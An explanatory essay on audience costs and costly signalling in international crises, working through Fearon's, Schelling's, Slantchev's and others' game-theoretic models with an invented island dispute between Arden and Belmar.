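# Audience costs and public records as signals of resolve in international crises

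## Crises, resolve and the cost of backing down

An audience cost is the loss a leader suffers for making a threat or commitment and then backing down, beyond what the leader would have lost by never making it. Political scientists use the idea to explain how one government can convince another that it is willing to fight. The audience may be voters, generals, allies or foreign rivals, so long as they can observe what the leader promised and then did. The idea dates from the 1950s and the term from the 1990s. Scholars still disagree about how often the mechanism operates.

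In an invented crisis, two coastal states, Arden and Belmar, both claim a small uninhabited island with good fishing grounds. Arden's prime minister learns that Belmar is loading construction crews onto ships and plans to land them there within the week. She can announce on television that Arden's navy will stop the landing by force, have her ambassador deliver the same threat privately to Belmar's foreign minister, or say nothing and decide what to do when the ships arrive.

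If Arden's prime minister makes the threat, Arden is the sender and Belmar the target. Belmar wants to know Arden's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight, or to accept other losses, rather than give way over the island. The prime minister knows a good deal about this, including how much her coalition depends on the fishing towns and what her admirals told her last night, but Belmar's government has to guess.

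### Why a deal usually exists

Both states would lose ships and lives in a war over the island, whoever won. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states that foresee such losses don't avoid war by agreeing on roughly what fighting would have given each of them.

In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In the general version, the stakes run from 0 to 1, state A wins a war with probability *p*, and the two states' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither state likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to war. This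 interval, the bargaining range, is as wide as the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever fighting is costly. The costs are measured relative to what a state stands to gain. A resolved state is one with a low *c*, either because war would hurt it little or because it badly wants what is in dispute.

The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling on war and that the issue is divisible. Even when an island seems hard to divide, states can divide fishing quotas or offer money. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon grants that indivisible stakes could in principle produce a rational war, but doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature.

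### Why asking doesn't help

So a deal exists, but Belmar doesn't know the least Arden would accept. In a modified version of the $100 example, the odds are still even and war would still cost Belmar $20, but Belmar can't tell whether it would cost Arden $20 or $40. A resolved Arden, with the $20 cost, would fight rather than take less than $30, while an irresolute Arden would settle for $10.

Belmar can offer $30, be sure of peace and keep $70, or it can offer $10. If it offers $10 and Arden is irresolute, Belmar keeps $90. If Arden is resolved, there is a war, which is worth $30 to Belmar. Belmar does better on average with the $10 offer whenever it puts the chance of an irresolute Arden above two in three. It can therefore rationally run a risk of war of nearly one in three, even though a $30 offer would have removed that risk. The uncertainty is entirely about resolve, since neither side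 has misjudged the military balance.

Asking Arden directly doesn't solve Belmar's problem, because an Arden that would settle for $10 does better if Belmar believes it needs $30. It will therefore say "we will fight", just as an Arden that really does need $30 would. This is cheap talk, a message the sender can send or later contradict without penalty. Fearon proves the point for a model in which one state announces what it would fight for and the other then decides how much to demand. If the announcement affects neither side's payoffs, then the demand and the risk of war are the same whatever the first state announced (leaving aside cases where the second state picks its demand at random). Cheap talk fails here because every type of sender wants the target to believe the same thing. Fearon notes that in some other bargaining settings it can credibly convey a willingness to negotiate seriously.

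July 1914 is his historical example. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military measures against it. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The Russian warning turned out to be accurate, but German leaders discounted it because a Russia that meant to stay out would have had good reason to give the same warning.

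Arden's prime minister faces this problem if she communicates privately. Her ambassador's message will reach Belmar, but if she later does nothing, no voter in Arden will know that she broke her word. Private diplomacy can still have value. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes a case in which Germany conveyed its position to Russia through diplomatic channels, in noncommittal language, without staking any reputation at home or taking any explicitly costly action. If such private statements can inform an adversary, they must do so through something other than audience costs. But the prime minister can't count on a private statement working this way, so she has a reason to look for a message that an irresolute leader would hesitate to send.

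### What counts as an audience cost

Suppose she goes on television, Belmar lands its crews anyway, and the navy stays in port. Compare that with the world in which she said nothing and Belmar landed its crews. Belmar has the island in both. The fishing towns have lost their grounds in both, and may well vote against her in both. Whatever she suffers in the first world over and above the second is the audience cost:

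audience cost = (her position if she never threatened) − (her position if she threatened and retreated), with the fate of the island the same in each.

Measuring audience costs requires subtracting the loss of whatever was in dispute, because a leader who retreats usually suffers both losses at once. Suppose a leader says the navy will defend an island, then gives it up without a fight. Fishermen may turn on her because they lost the island, while other voters may turn on her because she didn't do what she said. Only the second reaction is an audience cost. Researchers studying real crises have trouble separating the two, since either could contribute to her defeat at the next election.

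Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), illustrate audience costs with numbers. Giving in to a resisting opponent is worth −10 to a leader, and war is worth −12 to an irresolute one. An irresolute leader would rather give in, so any threat to fight is a bluff, meaning a threat made by a sender who would back down if the target resisted. If the leader publicly promises not to back down, giving in becomes worth −16, because it brings humiliation as well as the loss of the disputed good. War at −12 is now the better option, so the threat becomes believable. The audience cost is 6, the difference between −10 and −16, rather than the full 16.

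An audience cost of 1 would be just as real, but the leader would then prefer retreat, at −11, to war. So knowing that the cost exists doesn't settle whether the leader would carry out the threat, which depends on how retreat compares with fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, make both comparisons. They use "audience cost" only for the loss from backing down relative to staying out, and separately estimate the consequences of backing down relative to a president's other options, including war. They conclude that audience costs can be so large, compared with the approval a president loses by fighting, that in some circumstances presidents are sure to prefer a war they won't win.

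Other work uses the term more loosely. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018) describes audience costs as the costs leaders incur when they back down against opponents in disputes between states. Read literally, this definition could include the fishermen's anger, and a cost that is large under it can be small under the stricter definition.

### Who the audience is

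Most writing on audience costs focuses on voters, but the audience can be anyone able to observe the retreat and punish the leader for it. The electorate decides a leader's fate in a democracy, but Slantchev points out that a much smaller group does so in an autocracy, such as senior generals or the heads of the secret police. Rival elites matter in democracies too, since an opposition party has every incentive to replay the prime minister's broadcast after a retreat.

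Audiences abroad may also react. Arden's allies may conclude that its promises to them are no more reliable than its threats to Belmar, and look for protection elsewhere. Belmar may push harder over the next island. States that have no stake in this island but expect a dispute with Arden some day can also draw conclusions, because the broadcast and the retreat are now part of a public record of threats, commitments and retreats that people at home and abroad can observe and later recall.

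Foreign and domestic audiences punish in different ways. Voters can remove the prime minister, a penalty that falls on her personally. A foreign government can't remove her, but it can treat Arden as a weak state for years, including under her successors. The two audiences may also disagree about whether a retreat deserves punishment, since a public relieved to have escaped a war might forgive one that alarms an ally.

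### Schelling's buyer and Fearon's leader

The idea that a person can gain by making retreat painful comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling says he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory ("not the book itself"). He then spent five years in Europe and Washington, first with the Marshall Plan, before he could do anything with it.

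Schelling's best-known illustration, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000. Merely saying so proves nothing, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the bet makes his false claim true. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

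Schelling pointed out that the seller can get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. One remedy is to bet with so many people that nobody could make a deal with them all. A national electorate fits that description fairly well, and Belmar can't easily pay voters to disregard a speech.

Schelling's essay also extends the argument from bets to speeches. A loud declaration commits the buyer as a bet would if paying more would cause him an intolerable loss of prestige or bargaining reputation, people would be certain to find out, and the seller understands all this. Schelling thought national representatives often did something similar before international negotiations, making public statements "calculated to arouse a public opinion that permits no concessions." He added that democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in their ability to commit themselves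 this way, and that if both sides did it they could end in stalemate.

Nearly four decades later, the political scientist James Fearon named this an "audience cost" and built a theory of crises around it. In his model, set out in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the cost of backing down rises as a public confrontation goes on. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished tying hands, which creates a cost the leader incurs only by failing to follow through, from sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, which the leader bears whatever happens next.

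A leader might not want her hands tied. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits Schelling with foreshadowing audience costs and Fearon with introducing the term, and argues that states mostly avoid binding themselves so they can stay out of the wrong war. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, studied American behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994 and found presidents less likely to speak publicly when the national security interests at stake were modest. Public scrutiny makes a bad outcome more politically damaging, and a leader can't be sure how the audience will react once she has appealed to it. Arden's prime minister may decide that the island is too small to justify a public threat and send the ambassador instead.

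### What has to hold

The broadcast can move Belmar through audience costs only if five things are true. If each had a four-in-five chance of being true and they were independent, all five would be true only about one time in three. They aren't independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly doubts compound.

First, the audience has to see the threat. Schelling insisted that staking one's reputation requires both the initial position and the final outcome to be public.

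Second, people have to recognise the retreat as a retreat. If the prime minister said that Arden would "respond to any landing", a stiff diplomatic note is arguably a response. Schelling observed that an opponent can help someone escape a commitment by blurring what would count as keeping it. Belmar might call its construction crews a scientific expedition so that she could back down without clearly breaking her word.

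Third, the audience must mind the broken threat enough to punish her, when it could instead be grateful that nobody drowned, and it must have some means of doing so.

The fourth condition is that the leader expects to be punished for backing down. A penalty she didn't foresee can't have made her careful before the crisis. Expecting punishment can also influence leaders even if none takes place, since those who fear a heavy penalty will avoid the retreats that would trigger it.

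Finally, Belmar's government must hear the broadcast, understand who could punish the prime minister, and believe that they would. Of the five conditions, this is the most dangerous to get wrong. If her voters don't care about broken threats, she is bluffing, and at worst Belmar calls her bluff. But if they do care, and she knows it, while Belmar thinks she can ignore them, she has given up her freedom to retreat without deterring Belmar. Belmar then lands its crews, expecting her to back down, and she sends the navy.

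## How one public threat can reveal resolve

The broadcast from Arden can affect Belmar's decision in two ways. The first is an information effect: some prime ministers who don't want to fight will stay off the air because they dread a public retreat, so Belmar can treat the broadcast as evidence that this one is serious. The second is a commitment effect: backing down is worse for the prime minister once she has spoken, so she may fight over an island she would otherwise have let go. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars of international relations had often confused. But a single public threat can have both effects, and a small game with invented numbers shows how much each contributes.

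### A game with three moves

Arden's prime minister either threatens or says nothing. If she says nothing, Belmar takes the island. If she threatens, Belmar can concede by calling off the landing, or resist by going ahead. If Belmar resists, the prime minister fights or retreats, and the game ends with no later disputes.

The island is worth 100 to each side. War gives Arden an even chance of winning it, worth 50, but has a cost *k*, so its war payoff is 50 − *k*. The cost is equally likely to be any value from 20 to 120, and only the prime minister knows it. She gets 100 if Belmar concedes, 0 if she stays silent, and −*a* if she threatens and retreats, where *a* is the audience cost. Belmar gets 0 by conceding, 100 if Arden stays silent or retreats, and −40 from war. Both governments know *a*.

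Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last decision. If Belmar resists, the prime minister gets 50 − *k* from fighting and −*a* from backing down, and so fights if *k* is below 50 + *a*. Because *k* is spread evenly between 20 and 120, 30 + *a* per cent of possible prime ministers would fight, and each point of audience cost raises that share by one percentage point.

If Belmar puts the chance of a fight at *p*, it values resisting at 100(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 100 − 140*p*, and conceding at 0. So Belmar concedes when *p* is above 100/140, or about 71.4%.

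### Three sizes of audience cost

The cheap talk problem arises when *a* = 0. A threat then carries no penalty, so every prime minister may as well make one. Only 30% of them would fight, far below the 71.4% at which Belmar would start conceding, so Belmar always resists and war follows 30% of the time. It wouldn't help if the unwilling ones kept quiet, because once enough of them did so for Belmar to start conceding, they would all want to make threats again.

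With *a* = 30, 60% would fight. If everyone threatened, Belmar would still resist every time, and the other 40% would each lose 30 and gain nothing. But if none of that 40% threatened, every threat would be genuine and Belmar would always concede, so any of the 40% could have gained the island by making a threat. The only stable pattern is therefore one where some of them bluff and Belmar resists some of the threats.

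Belmar will mix between conceding and resisting only if the two are equally good, which requires 71.4% of threats to be genuine. Out of 100 possible prime ministers, 60 would fight, so there must be 60/0.714 = 84 threats. The other 24 are bluffs from the 40 who would retreat, so 60% of those 40 bluff. They will mix between bluffing and silence only if the two are worth the same. If Belmar resists with probability *r*, then 100(1 − *r*) = 30*r*, so *r* is 100/130, or 77%. War occurs only if the prime minister would fight and Belmar resists, so its probability is 60% × 77% = 46%.

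With *a* = 50, 80% of prime ministers would fight. Even if all of them threaten, the chance of a fight is 80%, which is above the 71.4% threshold, so Belmar concedes. All of them therefore threaten, and there is no war. One in five is bluffing, but Belmar doesn't learn which ones because it concedes to them all.

So a moderate audience cost makes war more likely here than no cost, and a large one prevents it. For costs too small to make Belmar concede outright, the chance of war is (30 + *a*)/(100 + *a*). It reaches 50% at *a* = 40, then drops to zero once *a* passes 41.4. The drop would be more gradual if Arden were unsure how much Belmar feared war, since some versions of Belmar would concede at lower audience costs than others.

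The effects of commitment and information can also be measured separately. When *a* rises from 0 to 30, the chance that a threatening Arden will fight goes from 30% to 71.4%. Thirty points of that rise come from commitment, because prime ministers with a *k* between 50 and 80 would now rather fight than retreat. Only about 11 points come from information, because 16 of the 100 possible prime ministers now stay silent. The threat works best in this game when every prime minister would make it, as happens at *a* = 50, even though Belmar then learns nothing about *k* from the broadcast. Belmar gives way because it knows that the broadcast has made retreat worse for any prime minister.

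That success depends on Belmar knowing the cost *a*. If *a* is 50 but Belmar believes it is zero, Belmar resists, and 80% of prime ministers go to war. Slantchev's lecture notes point out that an autocrat used to one political system may not believe that a democratic leader faces different constraints.

### Tying hands or sinking costs

Fearon's 1997 article compares tying hands in this way with sinking costs. Suppose Arden can't generate audience costs, but can back a threat by spending 30 on a naval exercise far from the island. Arden loses the money whether it fights or retreats, so the spending doesn't affect that choice, and still only 30% of prime ministers would fight. Belmar is indifferent between resisting and conceding when 42 of every 100 prime ministers make threats, so 12 of the 70 unwilling ones bluff. A successful bluff now brings 100 − 30 = 70 and a failed one −30, so bluffers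 break even when Belmar resists 70% of threats. War therefore happens 21% of the time, which is 70% of the 30% who would fight.

| What the threat carries | Would fight if resisted | Bluffers among the rest | Threats Belmar resists | Chance of war | Arden's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 30% | All | All | 30% | 4.5 |
| Audience cost of 30 | 60% | 60% | 77% | 46% | 13.8 |
| Audience cost of 50 | 80% | All | None | 0% | 100 |
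| Sunk cost of 30 | 30% | 17% | 70% | 21% | 3.2 |

When each signal has a cost of 30, Arden does better with the audience cost than with the exercise, although the risk of war is more than twice as high. A prime minister with a *k* of 40, for example, would fight in either case. The broadcast is worth about 31 to her on average and the exercise only 7, because she always bears the cost of the exercise and never incurs the audience cost. Fearon found the same pattern in his models, where leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the ability to tie their hands raises the risk of war.

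Sunk costs signal resolve better when they are higher for irresolute challengers than for resolute ones. In one of Slantchev's classroom games, victory is worth 10, and escalating subtracts 5 from a tough (resolute) challenger's payoff and 11 from a weak one's. A weak challenger would lose by escalating even if the defender gave in at once, so only tough challengers escalate, the defender concedes, and there is no war. If escalating subtracts only 7 from a weak challenger's payoff, some weak challengers bluff, as they do when it subtracts nothing, but the defender resists only 15% of the time instead of half the time.

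Fearon's other main result is that leaders never bluff with either type of signal. In the table, 60% of unwilling prime ministers bluff at an audience cost of 30 because the example fixes the size of that cost instead of letting leaders choose it, as Fearon does.

Suppose Arden's prime minister could choose. If bluffers were copying a pledge that carried a cost of 30, a determined prime minister could make a stronger one. She could name a date, promise to resign if she failed, and repeat it every evening. The stronger pledge costs her nothing extra, because either Belmar gives in or she fights, and she pays only for a retreat she doesn't intend to make. Determined leaders would move to the stronger pledge, leaving only bluffers behind the weaker one, and Belmar would stop taking the weaker one seriously. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, traces the no-bluffing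 result to this freedom to create costs of any size. (Strictly, some equilibria with bluffing do exist, but they fail a standard test that game theorists use to discard outcomes resting on implausible beliefs.)

At an audience cost of 70, every possible prime minister in the example would fight if resisted, including the one for whom war costs 120. None of them is bluffing, because the pledge has made even those who would otherwise have backed down willing to fight. So a leader who makes a threat without bluffing may not have wanted to fight all along.

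Fearon found the result puzzling because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model seems plausible but doesn't apply in every real case. One possible explanation, suggested by the example, is that voters will only punish a broken threat so much. A determined leader then can't make a threat too risky for bluffers to copy, so bluffing becomes possible again.

### Lock-in

At an audience cost of 30, half of the wars in the example involve a prime minister whose *k* is between 50 and 80. She would rather have stayed silent than fight a war, and without the broadcast she would have given up the island. She is in lock-in, meaning that retreat has become worse for her than fighting.

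A weak challenger may risk a public commitment if the defender is likely enough to give in. In one of Slantchev's examples, the challenger doesn't know whether the defender is weak or tough, but there is a two in three chance that it is weak. If the challenger makes a public commitment, a weak defender gives in, which is worth 10 to the challenger. A tough defender resists, and the challenger's audience costs then force a war worth −15 to a weak challenger. For a weak challenger, the commitment is therefore worth (2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 15), or about 1.7, compared with 0 for leaving things alone. So even a weak challenger makes the commitment, and war follows one time in three. Slantchev calls this outcome "war with regret" because the challenger wishes it had never started the crisis, although the gamble was sensible at the time.

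The danger grows when both sides make public threats. Two governments that would each rather concede than fight can commit themselves publicly, each hoping the other will give way, and end up in a war neither wanted. If audience costs also rise as the crisis continues, the governments can gradually reach the point where neither will back down.

Reiter doubts that governments behave as Fearon's comparison of the two signals suggests. He argues that leaders who want to strengthen a threat are more likely to sink costs, and that when they do tie their hands, they tie them as loosely as they can. Slantchev's example is consistent with both views. If war with a tough defender were worth less than −20 to the weak challenger, it would do better to stay quiet than to gamble. Tying hands can therefore be the better signal in an ordinary dispute but a terrible one between nuclear powers, Reiter's main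 concern.

The risk of war within a crisis also differs from the overall risk of war. Belmar might never load its ships if it expected Arden to make a threat that Arden would have to carry out. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates that larger audience costs would produce more peace worldwide, partly because they discourage opponents from starting disputes. The one-shot game can't show this effect because it begins after Belmar has made its plans.

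### Do audience costs have to be large?

In the example, Belmar gives way every time only if the prime minister's audience cost for retreating is more than 41, on an island worth 100. Slantchev doubts that real audience costs get this big. Tying hands can create a new willingness to fight only if peace with humiliation is worse for the leader than war. He calls this assumption "heroic" when the comparison is between something as vague as national honour and the destruction of lives and property. He concedes in his lecture notes that leaders seldom do the fighting themselves, but he still thinks the assumption is demanding.

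Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that one side gets the whole island. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a leader publicly demands a certain share of what is in dispute, and the other state then makes an offer. The leader incurs an audience cost in proportion to how far the final deal falls short of the demand.

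The earlier $100 example can show the effect, with invented figures for the audience cost. In that example, Belmar chose between a safe offer of $30 and a gamble on $10, which only an irresolute Arden would accept. Suppose Belmar thinks there is a 75% chance that Arden is irresolute. That is above the two-in-three threshold for gambling, so Belmar offers $10, and there is a 25% chance of war.

Now Arden's prime minister first demands $25 on television, and each dollar by which a deal falls short of that costs her the equivalent of $2. If she is irresolute, an offer of $20 is now worth only $10 to her, the same as war, because the $5 shortfall costs her $10. The least she will accept therefore rises from $10 to $20. If she is resolved, she still needs $30, which meets the demand. Belmar's low offer therefore has to rise to $20, and it is worth the risk of war only if the chance that Arden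 is irresolute is above 80%. At 75%, Belmar prefers to offer $30 and be sure of peace.

The chance of war has fallen from 25% to zero, but Belmar has learned nothing about Arden, because either type of prime minister would have made the same demand. The demand only made a low offer a worse gamble for Belmar. Tarar and Leventoğlu describe this as bargaining leverage rather than signalling.

A resolved Arden could try to prove its resolve by demanding more, say $60, which would force Belmar to offer $50. But an irresolute prime minister would copy that demand, because an offer of $50 leaves her better off than one of $10, even after the penalty for falling short. Only a demand above $90 would deter her. After such a demand, a resolved Arden needs more than $70, which is more than Belmar will pay to avoid a war, so they fight even though Belmar now knows that Arden is resolved. In Tarar and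 Leventoğlu's model, every fully revealing equilibrium ends in war when the leader is resolved, so public commitments reveal resolve without preventing any war that would otherwise have happened.

In a later article, *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013) found that audience costs can make war less likely even when they are too small to create a commitment to fight where none existed. This partly weakens Slantchev's objection, since a prime minister who could never make herself prefer war to losing the island might still get a better settlement over it. But accepting this answer means giving up much of the original claim, that a public threat helps because the other side learns something true from it.

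Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming any particular sequence of offers. Liu imagines a powerful mediator who wants to rule out war entirely and asks each leader how resolved she is. The mediator has no way to discourage exaggeration, because normally the risk of war does that. Each leader therefore gives whatever answer brings her the best settlement, however audience costs work. Liu still thinks audience costs can usefully discipline leaders when some risk of war is acceptable.

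### Sending the fleet

Arden's prime minister could also send warships to the island instead of broadcasting a threat. Fearon acknowledged that pure cases of sinking costs are rare, and Slantchev argues that mobilisation ties hands as well. Arden can't recover what it spends on fuel and wages, but the ships also improve its chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive compared with retreating. They also make war worse for Belmar, which a speech cannot do.

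This third effect can determine whether the defender concedes. In Slantchev's lecture notes, a tough defender gets −10 by conceding and either −1 or −5 from war, depending on the challenger. Audience costs can't make this defender concede, because it prefers war however firmly the challenger is committed. If mobilisation lowers both war payoffs by 10, to −11 and −15, the defender concedes.

In Slantchev's 2005 model, both states choose how much to mobilise. One state holds a territory and decides how heavily to defend it. A challenger then decides whether to mobilise against that state. Only the challenger knows how much it values the territory, on a scale from 0 to 1. The holder can give up or stand firm, and if it stands firm, the challenger decides whether to attack.

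Bluffing returns in this model. In one numerical example, war is costly for the challenger, so the holder takes a chance and spends only 0.07 on defence. The challenger can make the holder give up the territory by mobilising forces worth 0.33, and does so if it values the territory at more than that, which happens 67% of the time. Challengers with valuations between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, because they would back down if the holder stood firm. They make up 13% of those who mobilise. The holder concedes anyway because the rest would fight, so there is never a war.

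A determined challenger has no reason to set itself apart from these imitators by mobilising even more, because the holder is already giving in and each extra ship costs money even if the threat succeeds. The stronger pledges that Fearon's leaders use for this purpose do not have that cost. This difference gives a second answer to Fearon's puzzle about why leaders bluff.

When war costs the challenger only 0.01 instead of 0.35, the holder spends 0.25 on defence, which deters bluffing. Challengers who value the territory below 0.36 stay out. Those who value it between 0.36 and 0.55 mobilise enough to fight but not enough to make the holder concede, so they go to war. Those above 0.55, the most determined, spend the most on mobilising, and the holder concedes without a fight. The overall chance of war is 19%, or 30% once the challenger has mobilised.

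Mobilisation can create a commitment even under complete certainty. In a version of the second example where the holder knows the challenger's valuation, it would at the outset rather give up the territory than fight for it. But once it has spent 0.37 on its defences, giving up is worth −0.37 and fighting at least −0.05, so it will fight, and the challenger backs off. Slantchev concludes in *Military Threats* that military threats can carry a lower risk of war than other ways of coercing an opponent, but that they are expensive and a token force is unlikely to work. The expense can also push a leader to settle the matter by force without trying coercion first.

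### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) identifies two other ways to combine these features.

| | Sender pays regardless | Payment depends on follow-through |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

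Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, but guarding and maintaining it takes money every year, and the risk of an accident continues. If the sender can't escape these payments, they would work just like sunk costs in the one-shot game. If the sender can close the base and stop paying, the target has to judge whether the sender will keep paying, and the sender may need a way to tie its hands to prove that it will.

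Reducible costs are costs the sender pays now but can offset by carrying out the threat. A government that buys medical supplies for a war has paid part of the war's cost in advance, but the money is wasted if there is no war. In the Arden example, suppose the prime minister prepays 30 of her war costs. If Belmar resists, fighting is still worth 50 − *k*, while retreat is worth −30. Sixty per cent would now fight, as with an audience cost of 30. Unlike an audience cost, the prepayment is also lost if Belmar concedes, so success brings her only 70. Belmar then resists 70% of threats, and war happens 42% of the time, slightly less often than with the audience cost. Quek expects reducible costs to raise the risk of war less than military signals that tie hands by changing the odds of victory do. In this example they still raise it well above the 30% for threats with no cost.

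Quek's survey experiments found that reducible costs were the only one of the four types of cost that made a threat more credible even when low. He thinks they may explain why governments so often send signals that appear low-cost and do little to improve their military position. For example, during the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. These would have done little for American forces in Berlin but could have reduced the harm to civilians at home if war came.

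Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. When Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he put his public standing at stake, paid to send the ships, and accepted the expense and danger of keeping them there for what he warned could be "many months". He also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would have left fewer Americans in danger if war broke out. Quek points to a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received it shortly before he decided to write his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. But he also received reports that American forces had gone on higher alert and that an invasion of Cuba was close, so it is hard to tell how much the hospital report contributed to his decision.

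## What happens when the cost of retreat grows during the crisis

In the one-shot game, Arden's audience cost is the same whenever its prime minister retreats. But a standoff over the island could last for weeks. She would repeat her promise, send ships and rule out compromise in interviews, and a retreat after all that would probably look worse than one on the second day. Belmar's president might be making promises of his own. Fearon's 1994 model treats this situation as a war of attrition, a type of game that the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to study contests in which each rival waits for the other to give up.

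### Racing to the point of no return

At each moment, each leader can attack, quit or escalate, which in the model means holding firm while the confrontation continues. If one leader quits, the other gets the prize, worth *v*, and the quitter suffers an audience cost. If either attacks, there is a war. War leaves each side worse off by *w* than if it had stayed out of the dispute, even counting what it might win. Holding firm carries no direct penalty, but it raises the audience cost of quitting later. In the simplest version, the audience cost starts at zero and rises at a constant rate *c*, so a leader who quits at time *t* suffers an audience cost of *tc*.

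Suppose the island is worth 100 to each side and war costs each side 60. Arden's audience cost rises by 4 a day because its press follows the dispute closely, while Belmar's rises by 2. On day 15, quitting would cost Arden's prime minister 60, as much as a war, and from then on she won't quit. Belmar's president reaches that point on day 30.

If both leaders know all this, there is no crisis. On day 15 the president would face a rival who will never quit, and he would rather lose 30 by quitting than 60 by fighting. He can foresee this, and waiting would only add to his audience cost, so he quits at once. Arden wins the island without loss because its leader would be the first to reach lock-in.

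### The horizon

Fearon assumed instead that each leader knows only his or her own cost of war, *w*. Suppose each side's *w* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120, and the other numbers stay the same. The crisis now has a horizon, a time after which nobody quits. It falls on about day 21, when Arden's audience cost has reached 84 and Belmar's 42. An Arden prime minister with a war cost below 84 never quits, and one with a higher war cost quits before the horizon. The cutoff for Belmar is 42. So 70% of possible Arden leaders would never quit, compared with 35% of possible Belmar leaders.

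Neither side attacks before the horizon, because it loses nothing by holding firm and the other side may still give way. After the horizon, neither can expect the other to give way, so if both are still in the dispute, they go to war. In the example, about a quarter of disputes end this way.

Beliefs change during the crisis because the leaders who will eventually quit do so at different times. At the outset, Arden puts the chance that Belmar would hold out to the end at 35%. That rises to 54% if Belmar doesn't give way immediately, to 76% if it is still holding out on day 10, and to 100% if it is still holding out at the horizon. In Fearon's interpretation, audience costs let each leader learn whether the adversary really prefers war to a settlement, and therefore whether attacking makes sense.

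But lock-in during the crisis can also make a leader prefer war to retreat. A Belmar president with a war cost of 40 can quit on day 5 at a cost of 10. He holds on because Arden might quit first, which makes waiting slightly better than quitting. By day 21 quitting would cost him 42, more than the war would, so he fights.

### How fast each side gives way

Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, derives the speed at which leaders quit. Call the two states *i* and *j*, and let λ<sub>i</sub> be the rate at which *i* quits, so that its chance of quitting in the next short interval Δ is λ<sub>i</sub>Δ. State *j* can quit now and lose *tc*<sub>j</sub>. Or it can wait for Δ, in which case it wins *v* if *i* quits and otherwise quits at a slightly higher cost. If *j*'s quitting is to be spread over time, with no date on which *i* can count, these two options must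 be equally good:

−*tc*<sub>j</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>Δ*v* − (1 − λ<sub>i</sub>Δ)(*t* + Δ)*c*<sub>j</sub>

Rearranging gives λ<sub>i</sub> = *c*<sub>j</sub>/(*v* + (*t* + Δ)*c*<sub>j</sub>), and as Δ shrinks to nothing this becomes

λ<sub>i</sub> = *c*<sub>j</sub>/(*v* + *tc*<sub>j</sub>).

The top of the fraction is what another day of waiting adds to *j*'s audience cost. The bottom is what *j* gains if *i* quits, which is the prize plus the audience cost *j* avoids. Each side's quitting rate therefore depends on the *other* side's audience cost. Belmar quits at a rate of 4% a day at the start, falling to 2.5% by day 15, while Arden's rate falls from 2% to about 1.5%. Waiting adds more to the audience cost of Arden's leader, so she'll hold on only if Belmar is more likely to give way. This is why, in Fearon's model, the side whose audience cost grows faster is less likely to back down. He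 expected a democracy facing an autocracy to be that side.

Adding up the rate over time gives the probability that *i* will have quit by time *t* if *j* holds firm:

*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(0)) × *v*/(*v* + *tc*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *Q*<sub>i</sub>(0) is the chance that *i* quits at once. It can be above zero for only one of the two states, because if Belmar might quit at once, Arden would do better to wait a moment than to quit at once too.

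### Why visible strength has no direct effect

What both governments can observe about the military balance, and about how much each side cares, affects the range of war costs they consider possible. That range determines who quits at once, but not how fast either side quits afterwards, because the cost of war doesn't appear in the quitting rate. The table varies Belmar's range and leaves Arden's at 0 to 120. The last two columns give each side's chance of quitting before the horizon if the crisis continues past the first moment and the other side holds firm.

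| Belmar's possible war costs | Quits at once | Arden quits later | Belmar quits later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 240 (visibly weak) | Belmar, 68% | 30% | 46% |
| 0 to 120 (equal to Arden) | Belmar, 35% | 30% | 46% |
| 0 to 60 (visibly strong) | Arden, 21% | 26% | 41% |

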